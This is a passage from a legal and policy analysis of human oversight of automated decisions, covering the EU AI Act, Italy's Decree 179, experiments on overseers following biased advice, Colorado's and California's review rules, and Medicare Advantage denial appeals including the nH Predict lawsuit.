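The 2030 date exists because the Act largely exempts systems that are already on the market. If a provider first sold a high-risk system before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the system's type and model, so the provider can keep selling new copies. It ends in 2030 for public authorities' systems but has no end date for those of private deployers.

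The lender could therefore move to vendor B in 2029 and introduce a system that is new to its staff and customers without the Act's oversight duties applying, provided vendor B first sold the model in 2026 and has not significantly changed its design. Much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Credit models are refreshed regularly, and Han's experiment showed that even a routine refresh can push an applicant across the threshold. A provider would probably argue that updating the same model with new data does not change its design.

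It is disputed when the right to an explanation in Article 86 starts to apply. *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro*, Dagnino's analysis of Italian employment law, treats it as common knowledge that this right has also moved to December 2027. But the amending regulation postpones three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which kept the general date of 2 August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among the postponed sections. Both readings are defensible, so an applicant who asks for an explanation today should rely on the GDPR as well.

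Companies are also waiting for standards and guidelines. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical specification from the European standards bodies, is presumed to comply with the law. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, took on a standard that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. In July 2026 the EU's lawmakers still cited delayed standards as a main reason for moving the dates. The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Articles 25 and 26, but the amended provision sets no deadline. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own guideline on carrying out Article 14.

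### Italy's decree on employment decisions

Italy's Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 took effect on 23 October. Under its Article 41, employers that use AI in decisions about their staff must have a person make the final decision to hire or dismiss someone, change a contract, impose a disciplinary measure or assess performance. Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026) explains that this person must decide independently and with real power to do so, and that the employee cannot waive this protection by consenting.

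An employer's decision that breaks this rule, including a dismissal, is void. This does more for the worker than any penalty in the AI Act, because a fine goes to the state, while a void dismissal means the worker was never validly dismissed. But the decision is void because no person really made it, whether or not it was wrong. An employer that loses such a case could presumably have a manager look at the same file and dismiss the worker again, this time validly under Article 41.

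Lawyers commenting on the decree agree that a signature is unlikely to be enough. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* advises employers to check that the decision-maker can understand the information behind the output, weigh it against the person's circumstances and depart from the recommendation. It also advises them to document what the decision-maker did. Workers can also ask for an explanation from a human that covers the AI system's influence and the main parameters. In Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026), the lawyer Ugo Ettore Di Stefano points out that employers may have to renegotiate their software contracts to get the information they need for this.

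Employers must tell workers in advance about the logic and accuracy of these systems. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Italy's Legislative Decree No. 179 Addresses AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the notice must also cover the control measures for automated decisions and the person responsible for the quality management system, so workers learn of at least one responsible person before any dispute begins. A companion decree, number 160, creates a criminal offence connected with high-risk systems and the omission of human oversight measures, according to Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And Work* (2026).

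The largest gap is in recruitment. Searching for candidates and selecting among them do not count as final decisions, even when they eliminate a candidate. Dagnino objects that rejection has the same effect on a candidate at any stage, and asks whether an employer could let software cut the field to two people and then follow its recommendation in choosing between them. Di Stefano adds that it is unclear whether an applicant who was not hired can demand an explanation.

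Dagnino regards the decree as a small addition to the GDPR, which already prohibited most of these decisions. The decree's main effect is to remove the exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. It binds only employers, whereas other recent Italian measures also covered companies that engage self-employed workers. A self-employed driver whose platform closed their account would therefore have to rely on other laws.

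### Do overseers catch errors?

The Italian decree and the AI Act both assume that a person with authority and information will improve on the machine's decisions. Some researchers have tested this by giving people wrong or biased advice and observing whether they follow it. Others have studied what staff did in real workplaces where a system went wrong.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports one of the largest experiments, run by the EU's Joint Research Centre. The experiment began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who played the part of applicants. To simulate work, they added up numbers for five minutes. To simulate a loan, they played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. The researchers trained models on the results. The "generic"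 models used gender and nationality among other inputs, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left those two inputs out.

They then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a fair model and 477 to receive advice from a generic one. They told participants which kind of model they had and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how much each characteristic had contributed to the grade.

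The warning made no measurable difference to how much participants relied on the advice. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Participants who decided without a model somewhat favoured women. Those advised by the fair model showed no such preference, while those advised by the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. Participants' own preferences also affected their choices, to about the same degree with the fair model, the generic model or no model.

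Yet the participants often rejected the model's advice. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. People can evidently distrust a model and still absorb its bias. Rejecting its advice often does not protect against this if the rejections have little to do with where the advice is wrong.

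This bears directly on the second item in Article 14(4). The participants knew that the generic model could discriminate, but that knowledge did not help. The comparison is only an analogy, because the warning was about discrimination, not people's tendency to over-rely on machines. The setting was also artificial: participants knew nothing about an applicant beyond what the model used, they received no feedback, and each choice was worth a few euros. In interviews, 13 of them said they wanted better guidance on when to override and would put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness if the two conflicted, so an employer that wants its overseers to question the model has to tell them to.

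*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that compared how people follow advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers. They saw the same prediction, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, alongside other information that contradicted it. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments.

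Alon-Barkat and Busuioc defined automation bias as deferring more to a machine than to a person, and that result shows only that participants did not do this. They may still have deferred too much to both and missed bad advice. The second experiment also found that participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from a machine or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants alert to discrimination: Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. If they are right, awareness raised by a national scandal in one's own profession can reduce this bias. A paragraph in a manual is unlikely to do the same, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

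A newer experiment found far more compliance with AI advice. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI systems with different racial preferences. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. With biased advice, they favoured the same group as the system up to 90% of the time. The qualified candidates were equally good, so following the advice didn't mean choosing a weaker candidate, and the bias was visible only across many decisions. A loan officer who confirms refusals one at a time is in much the same position, which is a reason to have someone review decisions in bulk.

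Explanations and practice do not reliably solve the problem either. The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people had an explanation of an algorithm and used the algorithm over several rounds, but still failed to learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

### The staff who noticed

The best evidence in favour of overseers comes from a real workplace, the hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Since 2016 a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

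The staff changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them to look for such errors. This held even for the highest scores, where the county's default was to investigate and staff needed a supervisor's approval to do otherwise.

The study is limited because it covers one county and the researchers observed a fault instead of assigning wrong scores at random. "Wrong" here means different from what the model should have produced, so the study does not show that staff could detect the less visible errors that occur when the model works as designed but misjudges a child's risk.

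The hotline staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they had grounds to question a score that did not fit what they knew. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had only the six characteristics on the screen, which the generic model had already used, so they probably could not have recognised a particular recommendation as mistaken. Their advantage would have been in noticing the pattern of discrimination, but seeing one pair at a time made that difficult.

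This explanation is an inference from two very different studies, and nobody has tested it by varying only the information. If it is right, the lender has another reason to show its officers recent bank statements as well as vendor A's score.

### When a good catcher makes things worse

Human overseers can catch an AI's errors, but they also reverse decisions that were right. *Human oversight of AI*, a research summary in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports that people both over-rely and under-rely on AI and sometimes introduce errors into accurate output. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI to begin with, and to hurt where the AI was better.

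The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a share *e* of a system's decisions is wrong, and that an overseer corrects a share *c* of these but spoils a share *s* of the decisions that were right. The share of wrong decisions after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*.

Review reduces the number of errors only if *s* < *ce*/(1 − *e*).

If 20 of 200 loan decisions are wrong, an officer who corrects 15 of them but also reverses 18 of the 180 correct decisions leaves 23 wrong, three more than before. An officer who corrects 15 errors does more harm than good if they wrongly reverse more than 15 correct decisions, or 8.3% of the 180. This limit is stricter when the system is more accurate. If only 2 of the 200 decisions were wrong and the officer caught both, two mistaken reversals would cancel the benefit.

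A raw count of errors gives each one equal weight, though some may matter more than others. A wrongly refused borrower loses a car, while a wrongly approved one may default and lose more. An overseer's discovery that the debt data are out of date is also far more useful than correcting one file, provided that the person in charge of the model hears about it.

The calculation also helps explain why an appeal can work better than routine review. An overseer who checks every decision sees mostly correct ones and has many chances to overturn them wrongly. People often appeal because they know something the lender does not, so the share of wrong decisions is probably higher among appealed cases. They also bring evidence, such as the creditor's letter. The experiments on overseers are weak evidence about appeals, because their participants had no affected person to hear from.

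### Green's critique and the best reply to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that such oversight often fails, and that the policies can also do harm by making flawed systems acceptable.

The argument begins with evidence that people cannot reliably do what the policies require of them. An agency may want to use an algorithm that makes serious errors, or that critics think is entirely unfit for the purpose, and answer the critics by saying that a human will make the final decision. The objection then loses its force, the agency adopts the system, and the errors affect people much as they would have without the human. When an error becomes public, the employee who approved the output is easy to blame, although the people who chose the system had more influence on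 the result. Uber's defence in Amsterdam took a similar form, and the first court accepted it.

Green proposes moving from human oversight to institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to adopt the system. The proposal concerns governments. A private lender has no electorate to approve its system, but a regulator could demand the same evidence.

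Defenders of the AI Act can answer that it does not allow human oversight to excuse a bad system. Paragraph 2 of Article 14 makes oversight secondary to the requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, and a provider that fails those cannot compensate by having a loan officer oversee the system. That is a fair description of the law, but its effect in practice depends on how strictly authorities enforce the other requirements, and those do not apply yet either.

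A better reply is that an organisation that gives up human review will probably let its software decide alone, rather than replace the review with democratic approval of the software. In Allegheny County that would have meant acting on every miscalculated score. Dropping human review would also remove the only participant, however mediocre, who can consider facts that the model has no input for.

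The reply shows that evidence of poor average performance is not enough to condemn oversight everywhere. It does not refute Green's whole argument, because Green does not propose removing people from decisions. Green's critique is most convincing for high-volume screening, where reviewers have the same information as the model and little time. It is weaker where staff have their own sources of information and permission to use them.

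There is still disagreement about who should have to prove what. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but it does not require anyone to measure whether they do. In a policy brief on the draft Act for the German economic research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) recommended testing human oversight and argued that nobody should rely on it if it fails to prevent harm or makes harm worse. That is close to Green's position, and it is a modest demand. If the lender already slips files with known errors into its officers' queue, it only has to count the correct decisions they wrongly change as well as the errors they catch. Until it does, an officer's signature on every refusal is no reason to trust vendor A's model more.

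## Colorado's rules for reviewing an automated decision

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. If software helped to produce a decision against someone, that person can ask the deployer for the data behind it, have factual errors corrected and, subject to conditions, appeal by requesting a human review. The EU AI Act entitles some people to an explanation but not to an appeal.

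The Act replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that the legislature dropped the older law's mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. Colorado now does less to prevent bad decisions and relies more on people challenging them, so their protection depends heavily on whether the appeal works. The Act left most details to the attorney general, whose Department of Law published draft rules on 11 August, revised them on 6 October and adopted the final version on 19 November.

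### When a tool "materially influences" a decision

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies only if a tool "materially influences" a decision. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Software that only summarises files or routes them to a person does not count.

Having someone check each result does not exempt a business from these duties, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains. This is an important difference from Article 22 of the GDPR. In Colorado, the lender in the loan example would have the same duties whether or not an officer confirmed the refusal.

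The Act does not define how small a factor must be to count as trivial. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked for comments on two tests. The stricter test would have exempted a tool only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The more lenient test could exempt it if independent information played a significantly larger role. The October draft used the lenient test. Crenshaw welcomed it on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026).

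The October draft also presumed that a tool had influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw a person's score or ranking and the decision matched it. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives the example of software that scores staff for promotion. The presumption would apply even if the manager also interviewed every candidate and read every file. The employer could rebut it by showing, for instance, that the manager independently analysed substantial other evidence and had the authority to decide differently.

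Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption also applies when a careful reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool. That is true, but, as in the Uber case, only the employer knows what its staff did. The presumption puts the burden on the employer, which can keep good records and use them to rebut it.

An employer can also point to a threshold that it applies consistently. This makes sense for a cut-off unrelated to the tool, such as the minimum grade average in the Department's August example. The lender's cut-off of 0.72, however, applies to the tool's own score. A lender might still try the argument, and the Chamber has asked the Department to exempt tools that apply cut-offs set by people.

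### The notice and the right to correct data

The deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses such a tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must send the person a description of the decision and the tool's role in it, and an explanation of their rights. It must also tell them how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the data. A lender may put all this in the notice that federal credit law already requires.

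The version number would help the refused borrower by identifying vendor A's model even after the lender had moved to vendor B. But the deployer has to provide these details only to the extent that the developer supplied them.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in the August draft, required the notice to include more: the principal reasons for the outcome, any score that contributed to it and any fact that led to automatic refusal. A deployer could not give "internal policies" as a reason, and it would break the rules if it could not explain how the tool had influenced the decision. Lawyers disagree about whether the October draft kept all of these requirements. Mondaq (2026) reports that the draft removed the separate duty to give principal reasons, although some examples still mentioned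 it, while National Law Review lists principal reasons among the required contents.

People can correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. The borrower could therefore have the debt figure corrected but could not demand a score other than 0.71. Under the August draft, if the lender had got the figure from someone else and had no documents to support it, her word alone would be enough to establish that it was wrong.

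Once the lender corrected the figure, she could ask it to repeat the decision process with the right data. The August draft did not require the lender to use the same version of the model, so after a change of vendor the lender could presumably use vendor B's model without examining the original refusal.

### What the August draft required of a review

The Act itself defines meaningful human review in some detail. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and must not default to the tool's output. The reviewer also needs training and enough information to understand the tool's purpose, limitations, inputs and main factors. The August draft turned this into working conditions:

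- Independence: where feasible, the reviewer must be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did.
- Training: the reviewer must know the subject well enough to recognise when more evidence would help, and to understand it.
- Authority: senior managers may not steer the reviewer's decision, and the deployer must protect the reviewer from retaliation.
- No help from the tool: automated decision-making technology may not assist in the review.

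Some of these conditions address problems that the EU AI Act leaves to the deployer, such as managers questioning every departure from the score. The ban on using the tool also makes sense given the experiments where people absorbed a model's bias while often rejecting its advice. Independence is the weakest condition, because a loan officer at the next desk would satisfy it.

The draft also required the reviewer to choose a kind of review that could change the outcome. In one of its examples, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because the software counted rental violations that an investigation had cleared him of. Checking the software would not help, because it never had the investigation's result, so the reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence. In another example, all the data are correct and show that the tenant always paid on time, which suggests that the software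 malfunctioned. The company must then investigate the software. If it finds a fault, it must fix the software and decide again or, if the software can't be fixed, review the evidence afresh.

In a third example, a shop's software turns down a customer for a store credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, then ends the review without examining the underlying evidence. The refused borrower could get the same treatment if she asked for a review without explaining why. Only her letter from the creditor would show that her case was more like the cleared tenant's. People who do not know which fact was wrong may therefore get a review that complies with the draft but could not have found the error.

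The deployer can also decline a review that would not be "commercially reasonable". The August draft listed seven considerations, including the harm to the person, whether the harm is reversible, the cost of the review and the deployer's size. A deployer that declines must justify this with specific evidence. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the decision caused a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. That presumption would help the tenant but probably not the borrower who wants a car.

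The deployer had 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to finish the review and reply. Where possible, it had to pause the adverse outcome in the meantime. The reply had to state the kind of review, what the reviewer considered and why the reviewer confirmed or overrode the decision. The reasons had to address the person's own evidence.

The deployer also had to record who the reviewer was, what training and authority they had, when they worked on the case and what evidence they could see. Uber could not produce such a record in Amsterdam. The Act requires deployers to keep the records they need to show compliance for at least three years after the decision. These records "may include" the version of the tool, whereas developers' records must include version identifiers and logs of changes.

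### What changed in October

The Act did not address who is responsible when a business relies on a tool that another company operates. In August the Department asked who should be responsible when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer follows its results. The October draft placed the duties on the company that makes the decision, which may hire the agency to help it comply. The employer therefore could not tell a rejected applicant to take the dispute to the agency instead. In the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem by extending Article 22 to the company that calculated the score.

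A company that builds another developer's tool into its own product must pass on the original documentation. If a third party holds the personal data, the deployer must tell the person within 15 days whom to contact. This helps, but an applicant may have to write to several companies to correct one fact.

The October draft also allowed outside reviewers. According to Mondaq, the contract must prevent the deployer from influencing individual decisions, although the deployer may still oversee the reviewer's general performance. A lender could still choose not to renew its contract with a firm that often overturned its decisions. The draft also allowed reviewers to use software that only summarises or organises the file, which saves time, but a summary could leave out an important document.

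### The adopted rules and the xAI lawsuit

At the hearing on 26 October, technology and banking groups objected to the tight timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws, Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. The Department adopted the rules less than four weeks later. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), they still require a deployer that declines a review to prove that the review would be commercially unreasonable. They also cover loan servicing and debt collection.

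According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (27 November 2026), the attorney general must issue a formal opinion after the rules are adopted and before they go to the Secretary of State, and the rules become final 20 days after publication. They must be published by 12 December to be final by 1 January.

Even then the attorney general may be unable to enforce them. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department intervened weeks later, according to AI CERTs. The case has continued under the new Act. Moore & Van Allen report that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until about 17 December, to ask the court to block the Act. A court order prevents the attorney general from enforcing the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. xAI may decide not to file, but if it files on the last day, the court would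 have to rule by 18 December for enforcement to begin on 1 January.

### A rejected applicant's timeline

Suppose a payroll clerk applies for a job in Denver in January 2027. The employer uses software to rank the applicants and interviews the top ten. He ranks fourteenth because the software's data show his professional certificate as expired, although he renewed it last year. The dates below are the latest that the October draft would allow. Anyone with a real case should check them against the adopted rules.

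| Date in 2027 | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The employer rejects him | |
| 3 March | He receives the notice of the adverse outcome | 30 days |
| 5 March | He asks for information about the tool and for his data | |
| 20 March | The employer tells him the tool's name, version, developer and data sources | 15 days |
| 19 April | The employer sends his data, and he sees the mistake | 45 days |
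| 21 April | He requests a correction and a human review, and encloses the certificate | |
| 1 May | The employer acknowledges his request for a review | 10 days |
| 5 June | The employer corrects the data, completes the review and sends its reasons | 45 days |

The process takes 124 days if the employer uses all the time it has. He could save almost seven weeks by requesting the review on 5 March, before he has seen his data, but he would have to guess what was wrong. If the software vendor holds the data rather than the employer, he might need even longer.

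By June the employer has almost certainly hired someone else. The August draft required it to pause the outcome "where possible", but few employers will keep a job open for four months because a rejected candidate might appeal. The reviewer could decide that the candidate should have had an interview, but the draft didn't require the employer to create a second vacancy. A pause helps far more when someone stands to lose something they already have, such as a tenant facing the end of a lease.

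He may at least get an interview for the next vacancy. Other applicants with valid certificates may have lost out in the same way, but the August draft did not require the employer to look for them or to make one person responsible for the tool. The employer might have caught such a pattern through the older law's risk-management programmes.

### Objections from businesses and critics

The Chamber of Commerce complains that the Department never estimated what compliance would cost. Crenshaw asks that the duties begin at least 12 months after the final rules appear or be phased in, with human review among the first. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt, but Crenshaw points out that the promise is not binding. Cost is a more serious concern for small firms because the Act has no exemption based on size. They can argue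 that a review would not be commercially reasonable, but they still have to send notices and keep records.

Businesses also say they lack the information the rules require them to provide. The October draft required deployers to name each source of personal data and presumed that they knew where their vendors had obtained it. Crenshaw calls this infeasible for companies with many suppliers and proposes that they disclose only categories, such as "consumer reporting agencies". The law firm Seyfarth thought the August draft's traceability demands might require new commitments from vendors. The Act requires developers to give deployers the information reasonably necessary for these disclosures, but developers may withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so.

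Categories of sources would be of little use to the refused borrower. If the lender told her only that her debt figure came from a consumer reporting agency, she would not know which agency to write to, and the same outdated figure could hurt her next application. The Chamber has a point about the work involved in naming each source, especially within 15 days. Naming sources only for disputed data would take less work, but people would then have to figure out what to dispute without that help.

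Consumer groups think the rules demand too little. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) submitted comments with two other organisations, and its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

The Act's exemptions are open to criticism. Mondaq reports that organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are generally exempt, which excludes many hospitals and health insurers. The Department has also said that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, even though it lists public benefits among the areas it covers. The Act excludes technology used to prevent fraud, and it covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. Both limits would probably exclude the Uber drivers whom the company deactivated for suspected fraud and treats as self-employed.

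The strongest objection is that only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so the payroll clerk cannot sue an employer that ignores his request. He can complain to the attorney general, but the office has promised to pursue egregious violations first, and one unanswered appeal is hardly egregious. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) explains that, until 1 January 2030, the attorney general must also give a business 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before taking action. An employer could therefore wait for the attorney general's notice before carrying out the review. People can still sue for discrimination under existing laws, but that does not help someone who lost a job because of an ordinary mistake.

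One defence of this arrangement is that private lawsuits would be expensive and a single regulator can apply new rules more consistently. That defence would be stronger if the attorney general had to answer each complaint. Without that duty, many people will have a legal right to a review but no practical way to get one from an unwilling deployer.

### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

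California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, a business can let people opt out, in which case it must use another process to decide their cases. Alternatively, it can use the tool on everyone and offer an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the result.

The appeal is probably more useful to the refused borrower than an opt-out. She had no reason to opt out beforehand because she did not know that vendor A's data were out of date. But someone who objects to automated decisions altogether cannot insist on an opt-out if the lender offers an appeal.

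California's rules apply to fewer decisions than Colorado's. They cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only tools that "substantially replace" human decision-making. A tool does not do this if a person understands its output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. The industry group CCIA (2026) wanted Colorado to move closer to this standard. California's rules would cover the lender whose loan officer merely compared 0.71 with 0.72, because the officer considered no other information. If the officer had also studied the applicant's bank statements, the rules would not apply, and the applicant would have no right to an appeal under them even if the officer had misread the statements.

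The payroll clerk might have no appeal in California either. Employers there do not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if they use a tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, as long as it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A tool can meet both conditions and still have the wrong expiry date for one applicant's certificate.

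## Medicare Advantage denials: appeals that succeed but are rarely made

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for older people and some younger disabled people. More than half of its members now get cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage plans. Nearly all these plans require prior authorisation for some services, meaning the insurer must agree that the care is medically necessary before it will pay. Members appeal only about one denial in nine, although most appeals succeed.

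In Colorado, the company that made the decision, or a reviewer it hires, conducts the review. A Medicare Advantage member can take a denial to a reviewer independent of the insurer and eventually to a judge.

### The route out of the insurer

The first steps of an appeal depend on what the insurer refused. If it refuses to approve care in advance, such as admission to a nursing facility after a hospital stay, the member or her doctor can ask it to reconsider. If the insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent review entity, as the health policy research organisation KFF explains in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

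If the insurer stops paying for nursing or rehabilitation that has begun, the member appeals directly to an outside body called a Quality Improvement Organization (QIO). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes the steps that follow.

| Level | Request refused in advance | Care under way stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The insurer | A QIO |
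| 2 | An independent review entity | The same QIO again |
| 3 | An administrative law judge | An administrative law judge |
| 4 | The Medicare Appeals Council | The Medicare Appeals Council |

After the fourth level, the member can go to a federal court.

The automatic transfer is useful because a sick person who has just lost an appeal doesn't have to find out where to send the next one or meet another deadline, but somebody still has to make the first appeal.

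Insurers typically answer a request within about a day, and they have 72 hours for urgent ones. Even so, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average. This delay is much shorter than the 45 days Colorado allows for a review, but many members pay a daily charge for the hospital bed while they wait. When an insurer stops paying for ongoing care, the patient has to pay for it or go without.

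### How often people appeal and win

In 2024, the latest year with complete figures, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests (7.7%) in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). People appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed. That is roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, with about 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

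These figures cover all denials, and the data do not identify which decisions involved an algorithm, so they cannot show whether AI makes wrong denials more or less common.

Figures for 2025 are less complete. The six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed, according to KFF. They did not have to publish the number of appeals, so the share of denials appealed is unknown. The drop in the overturn rate from 81% to 67% may not be real, because the 2025 average covers fewer insurers and excludes urgent requests.

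### What the successful appeals say about everyone else

In 2024, people appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage denials, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore corrected about 9.6% of all denials (0.12 × 0.80), leaving more than 90% in place.

The 80% doesn't show that insurers wrongly denied over three million requests, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Doctors are more likely to appeal when the records clearly support the patient, so the unappealed cases may be weaker. They could also be just as strong, if the patients were too ill to appeal or had nobody to help them. Many nursing home residents, for example, would need somebody else to appeal for them. In June 2024, insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations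 Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

Let *u* be the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If appeals always reach the right answer, the share of all denials that were wrong is

*av* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

The appeal figures give no information about *u*. The total is 9.6% if none of the unappealed denials were wrong, and 97.6% (9.6% + 88%) if all of them were. The same calculation with the inspector general's figures for June 2024 gives almost as wide a range for each of three kinds of care after a hospital stay.

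| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |

The success rate of appeals depends on the type of care and on the insurer. For inpatient rehabilitation alone, it ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Nursing facilities have the fewest appeals and the highest success rate, perhaps because people appeal only the strongest cases. The high success rate could also mean that insurers deny nursing care too readily.

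There is some evidence that further appeals would often succeed. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, while the success rate stayed above 80%. If the additional appeals had been much weaker, the success rate should have fallen. This evidence is weak because the mix of services and the rules also changed.

Even the lower figure of 9.6% is not a firm minimum, because a reversal does not prove that the denial was wrong. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. An insurer may also reverse a denial to keep the case from the independent reviewer, since losing there lowers the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. The inspector general's office has suggested a more favourable explanation, that insurers examine their denials more carefully when they know an outsider will see them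 next. Either response to outside review would help to explain why appeals succeed less often in privately managed Medicaid plans (47%) and plans on the federal insurance marketplace (43%), where such review is not automatic.

The best way to estimate the share of wrong denials is to have independent clinicians review a random sample, including denials nobody appealed. The inspector general's office did this for a 2022 report on denials from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is near the bottom of the range, but 13% of the denials in 2024 would still be more than 500,000. The invented lender could have independent reviewers check a random sample of a hundred unappealed refusals each quarter, instead of guessing from its few appeals how many of the other refusals were wrong.

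### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, owns naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for UnitedHealth's plans and for other insurers. NaviHealth's nH Predict tool compares a patient with about six million others in its database and estimates how long the patient will need care. In November 2023, the families of two members who had died sued in federal court in Minnesota.

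Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* describes two patients' cases as alleged in the complaint against UnitedHealth. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth decided that he could safely leave his nursing facility, although a physical therapist had noted that his muscles were paralysed and weak. He lost his appeal and stayed for another year until he died, at a cost of about $150,000. Dale Tetzloff, recovering from a stroke, won an appeal that extended his cover from 20 days to 40. His doctor had recommended 100 days, and he paid about $70,000 for further care.

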